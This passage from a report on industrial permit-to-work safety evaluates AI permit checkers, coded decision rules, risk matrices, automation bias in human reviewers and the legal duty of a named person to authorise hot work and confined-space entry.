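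Writing down the required information had a more consistent effect. When the price list specified what the notes had to contain, the four models correctly identified missing information in 44 of 56 judgements, compared with 29 when it did not, and all four improved. A permit form that states exactly what counts as proof of isolation might help a model in the same way.

The quotation rule sometimes discarded correct judgements because the model had not quoted properly. A more serious weakness for permits is that an exact quotation can still mislead. For example, a model could claim that the welding crew had finished the isolation and quote "isolated before start" from a form that says "to be isolated before start".

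*RuleWeaver* (2026) tested how well models follow written rules without a program to apply them. It gave models 200 complex rules, and scenarios that each depended on five of them. The best model at finding the relevant rules cited about 73% of them, so on average it missed more than one of the five. The models handled exceptions especially poorly. The researchers had switched off step-by-step reasoning wherever they could, so the models might do better in normal use.

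*Confidently Wrong* (Simpson, Kozak and Doake, 2026) examines exceptions to exceptions. For example, a permit rule might require isolation unless the pipe is empty, but still require it for an empty pipe that has ever held toxic liquid. In March 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 got 61 of 68 cases right under an invented law on certifying spacecraft. The researchers ran each of the seven failed cases ten times, and the model was wrong all 70 times. All seven were wrongful refusals. A prompt that warned the model about exemptions cut wrongful refusals to four but caused 20 wrongful approvals, where there had been none. That change would make a permit checker much more dangerous, because it could approve unsafe work.

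By April most of the seven errors had disappeared, although the model's name had not changed. A similar change could just as easily introduce errors, and a site would get no notice. Simpson and colleagues work for Aethis, which developed a competing product that runs the rules as code. The product was right in all 225 of the main test cases, but this was inevitable because the reference answers came from the same coded rules. Stronger evidence is that it also beat three leading models on 949 legal cases with answers from outside the company.

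A model that writes the rules as code afresh for every case can still get them wrong. *DeonticBench* (Dou, Brena and colleagues, 2026) tested this with tax law, airline baggage fees, and immigration and housing rules. On hard baggage cases, OpenAI's o3 was right 38% of the time when it answered directly and 91% when it wrote a program after seeing examples. On hard yes-or-no tax questions, the same change lowered Claude Sonnet 4.5's macro-F1 from 0.70 to 0.29. The models often wrote programs that ran without errors but gave the wrong answer. At a site, engineers would write and check the program once, so the model could not reinterpret the rules for each crew.

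*Policy-as-logic for robust reasoning over rules* (2026) found that rules run as formal logic withstood small changes in wording. The approach brought limited benefit for subjective criteria, such as whether a message is intended to cause harm, because models made too many errors in turning the text into facts. It is therefore much better suited to checking whether a gas test is less than two hours old than to judging whether a crew is experienced enough.

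Explicit rules may also be more useful for identifying which cases to refer to a person than for deciding the cases themselves. In *Policy-as-Skill* (2026), a system that linked each type of decision to its own policy text had an F1 score of 0.85 for identifying cases that needed human review, compared with 0.70 for an ordinary system that searched the policies. Its decisions were right only 54% of the time, compared with 50% for the search system. Adding a program that could overrule the model raised accuracy to 61% but made results worse on some types of task.

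All such scores need some caution because the tests contain errors. *Follow the Policy, Fail the Benchmark* (Xiao and Cai, 2026) reports an audit of nine sets of test cases on applying written policies. In one tax test, the scoring program deleted decimal points, so it treated a correct answer of $259,487.13 as nearly $26 million. Correcting this raised the share of accepted answers by more than 80 percentage points for each of three models.

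They also found a faulty program among the reference answers in *DeonticBench*. It should have given one $2,000 tax exemption to a taxpayer and another to her father. Instead it counted the father twice and left out the taxpayer, which still gave the correct total of $4,000. A permit program that required two locked valves could make a similar mistake by counting one valve's lock twice, and it would pass every test in which both valves were locked. Unlike with an opaque model, an engineer can find the fault by reading the program.

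### Rudin's argument for readable models

In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Cynthia Rudin (2018) argues that developers should build models people can understand instead of explaining opaque ones. She argues that any explanation of an opaque model must be wrong in some cases, because an explanation that always matched the model could replace it.

Rudin's main example is COMPAS, a commercial product that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will be arrested again. It uses more than 130 factors, and its formula is secret. On data from one Florida county, a list of three rules based on age, sex and previous offences was about as accurate as COMPAS. Rudin adds that a form with so many factors is easy to fill in wrongly. If each of 130 entries has a 1% chance of a typing error, about 73% of forms will contain at least one (1 − 0.99¹³⁰).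 For the same reason, a short permit table is less likely to be filled in wrongly than a long one.

Readable models can also become more accurate because people can see their faults. When Rudin worked on predicting failures in New York's electrical grid, the accuracy of different algorithms varied by at most 1%. Interpreting the results, finding faults in the data and trying again improved accuracy more. Readable rules help people to use information that the model lacks. An issuing authority who knows that operators emptied the tank that morning can see from the table that the distance rule did not account for this.

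Rudin's evidence comes mostly from structured data, such as ages and numbers of offences, and she accepts that readable models take more effort and expertise to build. Much of a permit is free text, and a short list of rules cannot replace a language model for reading it. Her argument therefore strongly supports using readable models to make a decision once the facts have been extracted, but only weakly supports using them to extract those facts from the text.

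A readable model becomes a site's stated decision logic only when responsible people have examined and adopted its rules. An algorithm can learn a short list of rules from past permits, including permits that someone should have refused. Rudin suggests that sellers of opaque models should at least have to report how accurate a readable alternative would be. A site could require this in its contract for a permit checker at little cost.

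### Fast-and-frugal trees

Some safety decisions may need only a few rules. A fast-and-frugal tree is a short series of yes-or-no questions where each answer either ends the decision or leads to the next question. A tree for welding might begin, "Is the isolation complete? If not, refuse. Did the latest test find gas? If so, refuse." Keller, Czienskowski and Feufel (2014), in *Tying up loose ends*, set out a method for building and evaluating such trees to serve both workers and managers.

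Short's doctoral thesis at the University of Surrey, *Enhancing Safety Risk Decision-Making in Safety-Critical Systems* (2026), presents a decision tree for safety-risk decisions in fields such as nuclear energy and civil aviation. Short interviewed practitioners about risks they had dealt with, turned their accounts into yes-or-no cues and used software to find the best tree. The resulting tree has four cues and two "unless" conditions. On the data Short used to build it, the tree flagged 97% of the cases it should have flagged (its sensitivity, or recall) and correctly left 80% of the other cases unflagged.

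The tree then classified all 24 independent real cases correctly. By the rule of three, a tree that was wrong about 12% of the time could still have done this. Short calls the result a proof of concept that needs larger trials. It is still evidence that practitioners' judgements can depend on a few facts, even when those judgements seem too complicated to write down.

For permits, a tree has one drawback compared with the decision table. It stops at the first reason to refuse, so the welding crew might finish the isolation, resubmit the permit and only then learn about the gas test. A tree makes more sense for a supervisor who has to decide on the spot, without software.

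### Jobs the rules did not anticipate

Rules can cover only the dangers that someone thought of. In February 2009 a contractor was killed while welding a crack in the bottom of a water tank at a ConAgra Foods plant. According to the CSB's list of hot work investigations, dirty water had leaked through the crack into a hidden space under the tank, where bacteria probably produced flammable gas by breaking down organic matter in it.

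The decision table would not have handled this job well. The tank held water, so the rule about stored flammable liquid would not have applied. The crew would have needed a gas test, but a detector beside the tank might have read zero while gas collected underneath. The last row refers anything the rules do not cover, but someone has to notice that the job is unusual. EHS Today's *CSB Issues Safety Bulletin on Hazards of Welding, Hot Work* quotes the board's view that almost all such accidents involved a failure to recognise every place where flammable gas could be.

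The site could add a rule that the crew must test every enclosed space near the heat. That would be a good rule, but it comes from knowing about the accident. After enough accidents the table might have a hundred rows, and it would have the entry errors that Rudin describes.

Combining the designs would be better. After the coded rules have run, an unconstrained model could look for further hazards and be allowed to change a pass to a referral, but never the reverse. A model that had processed many accident reports might well flag possible gas under a leaking tank, but there is no guarantee that it would. SafeTRANS reports that even a structured workflow, which identified hazards better than simply asking a model, found a less complete set of hazards than experts did.

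### Judgement that experts cannot write down

Experienced people also rely on knowledge that they find hard to put into words. The consultancy Arthur D. Little gives this as a reason for using machine learning in safety assessments, since expert knowledge is "notoriously difficult to encode in conventional computer algorithms". The firm may have a commercial interest in this argument, but the difficulty is familiar to anyone who has tried to write a procedure. Green, McNaught and Saddington (2022), in *Engineering maintenance decision-making with unsupported judgement under operational constraints*, study engineers who have to rely on their own judgement because they are short of time, resources or information.

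The objection is convincing against decision logic that replaces the expert, but much less so against logic that sets a minimum. With the welding table, the issuing authority can still refuse a job that passes every rule if something feels wrong, and does not have to explain the feeling. It cannot approve a job that the rules do not allow.

The drawback is that an expert will sometimes be right that a rule is too strict. For example, a crew might have to repeat a gas test in an open yard where there has never been any gas. The override rule exists for such cases. If people use it every week for the same reason, that reason probably belongs in the table as a condition.

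Test pilots seem to divide the work in a similar way. *Uncovering the Test Pilots' Risk Management Framework* (2026) describes how they used statistical tools for the predictable parts of a system and cautious rules of thumb for the complex parts, where the statistics were unreliable. The approach was less efficient, but it kept the identified risks under control. It also suggests that a rule can be useful without a precise probability, as with "stop if the reading rises", which is clear even if nobody can say how likely an explosion is.

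### Answers written to pass

A crew that knows the rules also knows which answers will get a permit approved. If the form asks whether the isolation is complete, a crew in a hurry can tick "yes" even if it isn't. Keeping the rules secret would not help for long, because people learn from each refusal, and it would stop honest crews from preparing properly.

Rudin replies that if people can game a system, its designers probably chose the wrong measures. With a good measure, the easiest way to score well is to do what the designers wanted. A box marked "isolated" is a poor measure. Lock numbers that the software checks against the lock register are better, because fitting the locks would be almost as easy as inventing the numbers.

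She is a little too optimistic about hazardous work. Someone can fit a lock to the wrong valve, or hold the detector upwind of the leak. Staff on Piper Alpha signed off work that they had not inspected, and they would have found a way to enter whatever a computer required. The site therefore needs inspections that do not depend on the form, and it can also look for patterns in the records. If recorded gas-test times began to bunch just inside the two-hour limit once it came in, but detector logs showed no change in when people took the tests, someone would be typing in convenient times.

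### Clear rules that are wrong

The risk matrix is probably the best-known stated logic in industrial safety. Cox (2008) analysed its mathematical properties in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* and found that typical matrices can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small fraction of randomly chosen pairs of hazards, in some cases less than 10%. They can give the same rating to very different risks, and a higher rating to the smaller of two risks.

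One of his examples, retold in *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (2021), compares two fuel leaks. One spills an ounce of fuel five times an hour, and the other spills 10 pounds once a week. Both happen often enough to get the highest frequency rating under an American military standard. The small spill has negligible severity, so its overall risk is rated medium, while the large one is rated high. But the first leak spills 840 ounces a week, or 52.5 pounds, more than five times as much as the leak with the higher rating.

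The errors are worst when frequent events tend to be mild and rare ones severe. Suppose a simple matrix divides both likelihood and severity at 50%, where severity is the share of a plant that an accident would destroy. It rates a risk low if both are below 50%, high if both are above, and medium otherwise:

| Hazard | Chance per year | Share destroyed | Expected loss per year | Rating |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---|
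| A | 45% | 45% | 20.25% | Low |
| B | 90% | 5% | 4.5% | Medium |
| C | 5% | 90% | 4.5% | Medium |

The matrix ranks the largest expected loss last. A random ranking would do better in such a case, as the blog Eight to Late (2009) explains in its account of Cox's proof. A company may reasonably care more about one catastrophe than about many small losses with the same total. That could justify rating C above A, but hardly B above A.

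Cox also notes that the ratings depend on subjective judgements, so two people can reach opposite results from the same figures. Vatanpour, Hrudey and Dinu used data on tainted blood to examine Cox's concern, and accept that a matrix can still help people discuss risks and separate the high from the low.

If a company puts its matrix into software, the errors remain, and the results may look more authoritative than they did on paper. But Cox could find these errors by mathematics alone, without waiting for an accident, because the rules were open to examination. This would not have been possible with an opaque model that produced the same ratings.

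### Which decisions need full logic

The case for all seven parts is strongest when somebody can prove the deciding facts and the software's output can either let dangerous work start or lead people to check a permit less closely. Gas tests, isolations and overlapping jobs fit this description. So do the yes-or-no questions in the Edison Electric Institute's incident model and decisions about whether the law requires an employer to record an injury, for which regulators have already written most of the logic. An instructed or unconstrained model should not be able to clear any of these alone.

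Risk ratings need both coded rules and judgment. Code can convert a likelihood and a severity into a score and send it to the right manager, and engineers can check the matrix for reversals of the kind Cox found. But deciding that a fire is "unlikely" requires knowledge of the site, which a rule such as "unlikely = 2" does not supply.

Stating the full decision logic would be a mistake for listing hazards, drafting HAZOP worksheets or suggesting why an accident happened. A complete set of rules for finding hazards would require a complete list of hazards, which nobody has. For these tasks it is enough to state the model's limits and a duty to refer. The limits should specify which types of job and document the model may handle, what information it must have, which version is in use and what people may not use the output for. A HAZOP tool might be limited to preparing drafts for a team meeting,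 with no authority to close an action.

A duty to refer needs triggers that software can detect, such as a missing drawing, an unfamiliar type of job or two runs that give different results. "Refer if unsure" is too vague, because a model can be wrong without any sign of doubt. The duty also needs a named person with time to deal with the cases. If the imaginary site referred 30% of its 20,000 permits a year, that person would have to settle about 16 every day.

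## Human approval: when a reviewer is an effective check

Most proposals for using AI on permits leave the final decision to a person and rely on them to catch the software's mistakes. How well this works depends on what the person does before signing. Researchers have tested this mainly with doctors, who, like permit reviewers, must decide whether to accept a computer's advice about a case they are responsible for.

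### Signature, review and independent judgement

A signature on a permit shows that a named person has accepted responsibility for it, as the law may require. It doesn't show whether that person also reviewed the AI's assessment or made an independent judgement. A review involves reading the assessment and looking for mistakes in it, while an independent judgement requires the person to reach a conclusion from the facts before seeing the AI's.

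Suppose an AI assessment of the welding permit correctly reports the old gas test and the missing isolation but leaves out the drain line. A reviewer who checks each of the assessment's statements will find no errors, and may sign as soon as the crew have fixed both problems. A reviewer who looks through the other open permits before reading the assessment has a much better chance of noticing the second crew.

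An effective approval has five requirements, and a company can look for signs that one is missing:

| The reviewer needs | A sign that it is missing |
|---|---|
| Time | Approvals take less time than reading the form would |
| Competence | The reviewer cannot explain why a gas test goes out of date |
| Access to the facts | The screen shows the AI's summary but not the detector's record or the neighbouring permits |
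| Authority to refuse | A production manager can overrule a refusal, or refusals count against the reviewer |
| A realistic chance of noticing an omission | The reviewer sees only the hazards that the AI listed |

Omissions are the hardest errors to catch because nothing on the screen is wrong. They may also be rare. The checker at the imaginary site passes about 19,400 permits a year, and 10 of them, roughly one in 1,900, are unsafe. An issuing authority could work for weeks without seeing an unsafe one, and would have little reason to keep looking.

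### Experiments with wrong advice

Automation bias is the tendency to rely on an automated system's output without adequate independent checking. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) distinguishes errors of commission, in which people follow wrong advice, from errors of omission, in which they miss a problem that the software did not flag. Approving the welding because an AI system called the old gas test valid would be an error of commission, and overlooking the drain line because the system never mentioned it would be an error of omission.

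*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues that measured errors of commission. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms on a standard scale. Each mammogram came with a suggested rating that the radiologists believed was from a new AI product. The first 10 suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong.

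| Radiologists' experience | Rated correctly with a correct suggestion | Rated correctly with a wrong suggestion |
|---|---:|---:|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the very experienced radiologists lost almost half their accuracy. The drop somewhat overstates the harm, because it compares readings with wrong suggestions to readings with correct ones, which may have helped, rather than to unaided readings. The researchers also made 30% of the later suggestions wrong, probably far more than a hospital would tolerate in a product. Rarer errors would do less damage overall, although people might be even less prepared for each one.

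Issuing authorities working alone catch 90% of unsafe permits, so if the two checks were independent, they would miss one of the 10 unsafe permits that get past the checker each year. If they were affected as much as the very experienced radiologists, they would keep only 55% of that ability (45.5 ÷ 82.3) and miss about five.

Other medical studies report similar results. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* cites a simulation with 223 health professionals in which correct AI advice made an accurate decision about ten times as likely, while wrong advice reduced accuracy to well below the unaided level. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a pathology paper, cites a meta-analysis in which faulty decision-support software made a wrong clinical judgement 26% more likely. In a simulation with 20 radiology trainees, *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence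 Risk Estimates* found that more training gave strong protection (an odds ratio of 0.09), but the size of the effect is very uncertain because the sample was so small.

There is some evidence that professionals show less automation bias on their own work. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found the bias and four that did not. Many of the nine gave paid online workers tasks they knew little about and had no reason to care about, such as predicting whether a criminal would reoffend. All four studies that found no bias used experts on tasks that fitted their jobs. The few studies that did find the bias with experts and realistic tasks had much weaker evidence of it. An issuing authority who knows the crew has a strong reason to be careful. However, the radiologists in Dratsch's experiment were experts reading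 mammograms and still showed the bias, so expertise and a familiar task are not enough to prevent it.

According to *Stuck on Suggestions*, evidence on the effect of time pressure is mixed, and the effect may depend on the task. A company shouldn't assume that giving reviewers more time will by itself make them more sceptical, but they can't check anything without enough time.

Process control has simulators suitable for testing automation bias. *Managing the unexpected* (2025) describes a simulated control room for a formaldehyde plant, with four groups of 23 people, mostly chemical engineering students. One group had AI support. In a related set-up, described in *Analyzing Operator States and the Impact of AI-Enhanced Decision Support* (2024), a suggestion box gives the cause of a predicted failure before the alarm sounds. Researchers could have the box sometimes give the wrong cause and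 see whether operators follow it. Applying the results to permits would still need care, because an operator who follows bad advice may see the pressure rise within minutes, while an issuing authority may never learn that a job was unsafe.

### What happens over two years

Experiments last an hour or so, but a site may use a permit checker for years. *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, 2026) followed nearly 400 radiologists, across more than 100,000 scans, as a hospital system introduced software that detects blood clots in the lungs. At first the radiologists rejected 30% of the clots that the software flagged. By the second year they rejected 12%, and each radiologist was reading nearly twice as many scans per month.

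Rejection rates may have fallen because the radiologists had learned that the software was usually right, or because they were checking less carefully. Patient mortality did not change, which is somewhat reassuring, but it is a crude measure of how carefully someone reads a scan. A site with the same trend in its permit reviews would face the same uncertainty, and would have to inspect a sample of the approved jobs to resolve it.

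A high rejection rate does not prove that reviewers are reviewing well either. In one study, when radiologists diagnosed a clot that the software had not found, both the radiologist and the software found no clot in 54% of follow-up scans within 30 days. Some of those diagnoses were probably wrong, although treatment may have cleared some of the clots. In another study, 227 radiologists read chest X-rays no better on average with AI assistance, even though the AI alone outperformed 78% of them. *Third annual transplant AI symposium* reports that the radiologists gave the AI's advice too little weight. On an industrial site, a reviewer who did the same could dismiss a correct warning about the drain line.

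### Explanations and the cost of checking

Evidence is divided on whether explanations help reviewers reject bad advice. *AI Consilium* (2026) describes a randomised study by Jabbour and colleagues in which systematically biased AI advice made clinicians less accurate, and visual explanations did not remove the effect. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that explanations sometimes increase trust in wrong recommendations. But *Trusting the Tool* cites research in which explanations reduced over-reliance when checking the AI's answer was easier than solving the problem alone.

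That difference probably explains much of the disagreement. Highlighting part of an X-ray shows a doctor where to look, but interpreting that area may be as hard as reading the whole image. On a permit, a reviewer can check "gas test at 06:00, work starts at 14:00, limit two hours" against the detector's record in a few seconds. "The residual risk is acceptable because the crew is experienced and conditions are stable" would take much longer to check, and a busy reviewer may simply accept it. Even an easily checked explanation gives little help with omissions, because it covers only the hazards the AI included.

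The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with AI suggestions. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion when this took extra effort, or when they had a more favourable attitude to AI. Permit software that lets people approve with one click but requires a page of reasons to refuse would therefore encourage them to approve permits they should refuse. Requiring the same short entry for both decisions would remove the difference in effort. For a hot-work approval, the entry could be the detector's number and the name of the person who inspected the site.

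### Siddique's model of reviewing an AI draft

*The Competence Shadow* (Siddique, 2026) mathematically models how an AI draft affects a safety engineer's search for hazards. The "shadow" is the narrowing of the engineer's thinking caused by reading the draft. The model measures the result as the share of all hazards found.

| Quantity in the model | Assumed value |
|---|---:|
| Share of hazards a person finds alone | 0.85 |
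| Share of hazards the AI finds | 0.65 |
| Share of possible hazards the reviewer can still think of after reading the draft | 0.8 |
| Share of effort left for looking beyond the draft | 0.3 |
| Share of newly found hazards the reviewer keeps, even though the AI did not list them | 0.7 |
| Share of the usual time that managers still allow | 0.6 |

Siddique assumed these values and calls them illustrative. Nobody has measured them in safety engineering.

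The model applies each reduction to what the previous ones left. For a hazard missing from the draft, the reviewer's chance of finding and keeping it is

0.85 × 0.8 × 0.3 × 0.7 × 0.6 ≈ 0.086

The AI finds 65% of the hazards, and the reviewer finds 8.6% of the remaining 35%:

0.65 + 0.35 × 0.086 ≈ 0.68

If a plant had 100 hazards, the AI would list 65 and the reviewer would add 3, for a total of 68. The same reviewer working alone would have found 85. If the reviewer had found 85% of the 35 hazards the AI missed, the two together would have found about 95.

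Two of the model's assumptions tend to overstate this loss. The first is that someone who spends 30% of the effort looking beyond the draft finds only 30% as much there, although the most obvious hazards usually turn up early in a search. The second is that the AI's omissions are as hard for a person to spot as any other hazard. An engineer who knows the plant might immediately notice that the draft had missed a leaking valve that everyone on site complains about. The model also assumes that the reviewer never deletes a correct entry from the draft, which tends to understate the loss.

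A company can avoid most of these guesses by measuring how many of the AI's omissions its reviewers find. If the AI is as good as Siddique assumes, its draft misses 35 hazards, and a reviewer would have to find 20 of them, or 57%, to match the 85 hazards that a person finds alone. A person would normally find 85% of the missing hazards, so the draft makes the analysis worse only if reviewers lose more than about a third of their ability to find what it leaves out. The mammogram results make such a loss believable, but those radiologists were accepting wrong ratings, which is a different task from searching for missing hazards.

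Two of the paper's numerical results also need correcting. The paper gives 0.74 as the lowest AI detection rate at which reviewing a draft is no worse than working alone. Writing *a* for that rate, its own formula requires

*a* + (1 − *a*) × 0.0857 = 0.85

*a* = (0.85 − 0.0857) ÷ (1 − 0.0857) ≈ 0.84

An AI that found 74% of the hazards would bring the total found to only about 76%. Under the model's assumptions, a company that relied on the printed threshold could therefore adopt a workflow that misses more hazards than its engineers did alone.

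The other correction concerns people and AI working independently and then combining their lists. Siddique gives 0.88 for this arrangement and compares it with 0.85 for one person. But the calculation uses three analysts:

1 − (0.3 × 0.4) − 0.7 × 0.15³ × 0.35 ≈ 0.879

The first deduction, 0.12, stands for hazards in a blind spot that everyone shares. The second stands for hazards that all three analysts and the AI happen to miss. Changing the number of analysts and removing the AI (replacing 0.35 with 1) shows where the benefit comes from:

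| | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---:|---:|
| One analyst | 0.775 | 0.843 |
| Three analysts | 0.878 | 0.879 |

With three analysts, the AI adds about a tenth of a percentage point, so almost all of the 0.88 comes from the extra people. It adds about 7 points to a single analyst, but the total is still slightly below 0.85. The formula also gives a lone analyst 0.775, instead of the 0.85 used in the rest of the model, because it deducts the shared blind spot even when there is only one analyst. The two figures are therefore not directly comparable.

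### Who should go first

Siddique's model favours having the person go first. The engineer lists hazards alone and then asks the AI for gaps. The AI could find 65% of the 15% that the engineer missed, but the model assumes that it loses 30% of that ability by following the engineer's list too closely, and that the engineer accepts 70% of its suggestions:

0.85 + 0.15 × 0.65 × 0.7 × 0.7 ≈ 0.90

This looks far better than the 0.68 for reviewing an AI draft, but the calculation gives the person the full usual time. Siddique's description of this working order says that time pressure affects the first assessment too, although the formula leaves it out. If managers cut the time by 40%, as the model assumes for AI drafts, the person would find 51% alone and the total would be

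0.51 + 0.49 × 0.65 × 0.7 × 0.7 ≈ 0.67

That is no better than reviewing an AI draft, so in this model a company that changed the order but kept the shorter schedule would gain nothing. Reviewing a draft with the full time would reach only 0.70, so the benefit of going first depends on both the order and enough time to think.

In a randomised trial with 70 American doctors and a customised version of GPT-4, *From Tool to Teammate* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2025) tested whether doctors do better when they consult the AI before or after recording their own answers. Doctors who consulted it first scored 85% on written cases. Those who answered first scored 75% on their own and 82% after seeing its advice. The difference between 85% and 82% was not statistically significant, but doctors who consulted the AI first did significantly better on the final diagnosis and next steps, by 8.9 points.

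The AI alone scored 87% on these cases (90% in the paper's abstract), well above the doctors, so following it closely was usually a good idea. This may explain the apparent conflict with Siddique's model. The trial also did not include deliberately wrong advice, unlike the experiment by Dratsch and colleagues. The AI-first order looks good when the AI is much better than the reviewer and bad when the AI has dangerous gaps. In hazard identification, the AI has often been weaker than the reviewer, as in the HAZOP experiment, where at most 37% of the models' scenarios were valid, but newer models could change that.

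Among the doctors who answered first, scores for the diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases after they consulted the AI and fell in 12. Comparing the answers before and after shows that the advice made some decisions worse. A company can't make this comparison when its reviewers see the AI's answer first, because nobody knows what they would have decided without it.

The AI can also follow the person. In *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* (2026), Everett and colleagues told the model to analyse each case before considering the doctor's answers. Its list still contained all three of the doctor's diagnoses in 14 of 29 cases, compared with 1 of 29 when it had not seen the doctor's answers. This influence can improve or worsen the AI's recommendations. On a permit, the AI might agree that a job is safe mainly because the issuing authority had already written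 that it was. Telling the model to do its own analysis first did not work well, but software can prevent the problem by withholding the person's assessment until the AI has finished its own.

This makes it better for the person and the AI to work independently on dangerous jobs. The issuing authority records a decision and its reasons, the AI assesses the original request separately, and the software shows both only after they are finished. A refusal by the issuing authority stands, but if they approved the job and the AI found a problem, they have to review the request again before signing.

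### Sixty permits on one shift

The imaginary site handles about 55 permits a day, so 60 on one shift would be busy but not extraordinary. An issuing authority who can spend ten hours of a twelve-hour shift on permits would have 10 minutes for each. If 40 of the requests arrive in the first two hours and cannot wait, the authority would have only 3 minutes for each of those.

The doctors in these trials needed about as long for cases on paper. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes an earlier trial in which 50 doctors averaged 519 seconds per case with access to a language model and 565 seconds without it. In the trial by Everett and colleagues, doctors took 631 seconds per case when the AI went first and 688 when it went second. At those speeds, 60 cases would take between about 8.7 and 11.5 hours. Many permits are simpler than a difficult diagnosis,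 but the trial times don't include any on-site checks, such as walking to the tank.

The table is based on assumed times of 15 minutes for a site visit, 8 for assessing the form and the neighbouring permits, and 2 or 3 for reading the AI's output. The longer reading time is for comparing two separate assessments, and the shorter is for reading suggestions about one's own. Each person has ten hours available.

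| Working order | Minutes per permit | Minutes for 60 permits | People needed |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| AI drafts, person visits and reviews | 15 + 3 = 18 | 1,080 | 2 |
| Person visits and assesses, AI looks for gaps | 15 + 8 + 2 = 25 | 1,500 | 3 |
| Person and AI assess separately, person compares | 15 + 8 + 3 = 26 | 1,560 | 3 |

On these figures, letting the AI draft first saves one person per shift. That is a large saving, and some sites would be tempted to cut staff further. If one issuing authority handled all 60 permits and spent 3 minutes reading each AI draft, they would have seven hours left, enough to visit 28 of the jobs. The other 32 would start without anyone having checked whether the form matched the site.

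The company could instead choose the order by how dangerous the job is. If 15 of the 60 permits involve work such as vessel entry or welding near flammable liquid, separate assessments for those would take 390 minutes, and reviewing AI drafts for the other 45 would take 810. The total of 1,200 minutes is all the time two people have, which leaves none for a dispute or a long walk. Coded rules could save some time by returning permits with old gas tests or unfinished isolations before anyone reads them.

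Cutting the visits would save more time than any change to the software, but it would be the worst way to save it, because people would again sign off work without inspecting it, as they did on Piper Alpha.

### Loss of skill and HSE's research

People who only read AI drafts get little practice at finding hazards themselves. *Trusting the Tool* cites recent research in which people using fluent AI assistance felt they understood the material well but learned the least. An experienced issuing authority may keep enough skill for years, but a new one who has never assessed a permit without a draft might never have developed it.

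Issuing authorities' loss of skill could go unnoticed until the AI is unavailable. The imaginary site receives about 17 unsafe permits a month. If its issuing authorities miss 10% of them when working alone, fewer than two get through in a month without the software. If lack of practice has raised their miss rate to 30%, about five do. Assessing 15 permits a shift before seeing the AI's answer would give them regular practice, and comparing the answers afterwards would show whether their performance was slipping.

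Safety professionals are aware of the problem. In a survey of 1,053 people in American industry, published by the National Safety Council (2026) with a software vendor, 65% named over-reliance as a key risk of AI. This does not show that they would notice over-reliance in their own work.

HSE's ThinkSHARP project aims to investigate how cognitive offloading, the transfer of mental work to a tool, affects human performance in major-hazard and critical-infrastructure industries, according to its published work plan for 2026/27. According to the contract notice, HSE's *ThinkSHARP* (2025), the consultancy Emlyn Square was to carry out interviews and surveys and help design an industry workshop between December 2025 and April 2026, for £49,800 before tax. The University of Nottingham is also involved. The team planned to use STPA, the method Tetteh and colleagues had AI models use to look for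 unsafe control actions, and SOTEC, a framework for finding the social and technical sources of a risk.

The project builds on SAFEHAZ, an earlier study of AI in high-hazard environments by HSE and Emlyn Square, which is among the grant winners listed in the UK AI Security Institute's *Strengthening AI resilience*. The ThinkSHARP survey asked engineering and safety professionals how they use AI for decisions and problem-solving. It was anonymous, took about ten minutes and closed on 17 April 2026, according to an HSE bulletin (2026). No results appear to have been published by early October 2026.

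Interviews and surveys can show how people use AI and where they feel pressed for time, but people cannot report hazards they failed to notice. A site can measure how often reviewers miss hazards by occasionally adding an invented permit with a known fault and an AI assessment that omits it. The software would have to cancel the permit before any crew could act on it, and the issuing authorities should know that such tests take place. If a site ran five tests a month and reviewers caught all 60 faults in a year, the rule of three would put their miss rate for faults of that kind below about 5%.

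## Legal responsibility, records and audit

Software cannot take on the legal role of the person who authorises a permit, however good its advice. The company and that person stay responsible, and after an accident they will have to show who decided what and on which facts. They also need a way to find bad decisions before an accident reveals them.

### Who must authorise the work

In the United States, OSHA's *§ 1910.146* (2018) covers confined spaces, such as tanks and silos, that may contain dangerous air or other serious hazards. Before anyone enters, the employer must prepare a permit and the entry supervisor named on it must sign it. The rule defines the supervisor as a person, "such as the employer, foreman, or crew chief", responsible for determining whether conditions are acceptable, so software cannot fill this role. Construction has its own confined-space rules, and OSHA's *Permitting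 process* contains the same signature requirement.

The rule does not prevent software from drafting the permit or looking for faults in it. Much of the rule would be easy to turn into code because it contains thresholds. For example, air is hazardous if flammable gas exceeds 10% of the lower explosive limit, or if oxygen is below 19.5% or above 23.5%.

The supervisor's check can be fairly limited. Before signing, the supervisor must verify that the tests, procedures and equipment are in place "by checking that the appropriate entries have been made on the permit". A supervisor might meet this requirement by reading a properly completed screen, without walking to the tank. However, the employer must also test the air and keep conditions acceptable throughout the job. Workers who enter the space may watch the tests. If they have reason to think the first evaluation was inadequate, they can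 have the employer evaluate the space again, even after an AI system's approval.

The welding crew are working beside a tank, not inside one, so a different OSHA rule applies in the United States. Under 29 CFR 1910.252, the individual responsible for authorising welding must inspect the area first, and a language model cannot do that inspection for them.

Directive 1999/92/EC, the EU law on workplaces with explosive atmospheres (EU, 1999), requires permits for hazardous activities, and for work that could become hazardous by interacting with other work, where the employer's explosion protection document calls for them. "A person with responsibility for this function" must issue the permit before work starts. Britain's Dangerous Substances and Explosive Atmospheres Regulations 2002 contain much the same requirement. The Major Accident Hazards Bureau (2014), part of the European Commission's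 research service, says in its guidance on permits that the issuer will normally be the supervisor.

A company might argue that the manager who sets up an automatic system "issues" every permit it produces. The European directive leaves a little room for this argument because it does not mention a signature. However, it refers to a person issuing permits before the work begins, and it is hard to say that a manager issued a permit they never saw. The American rule leaves almost no room, since it requires a named supervisor to sign for each entry. Both texts are older than language models, and the argument appears to be untested in court.

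### Britain's goal-setting law

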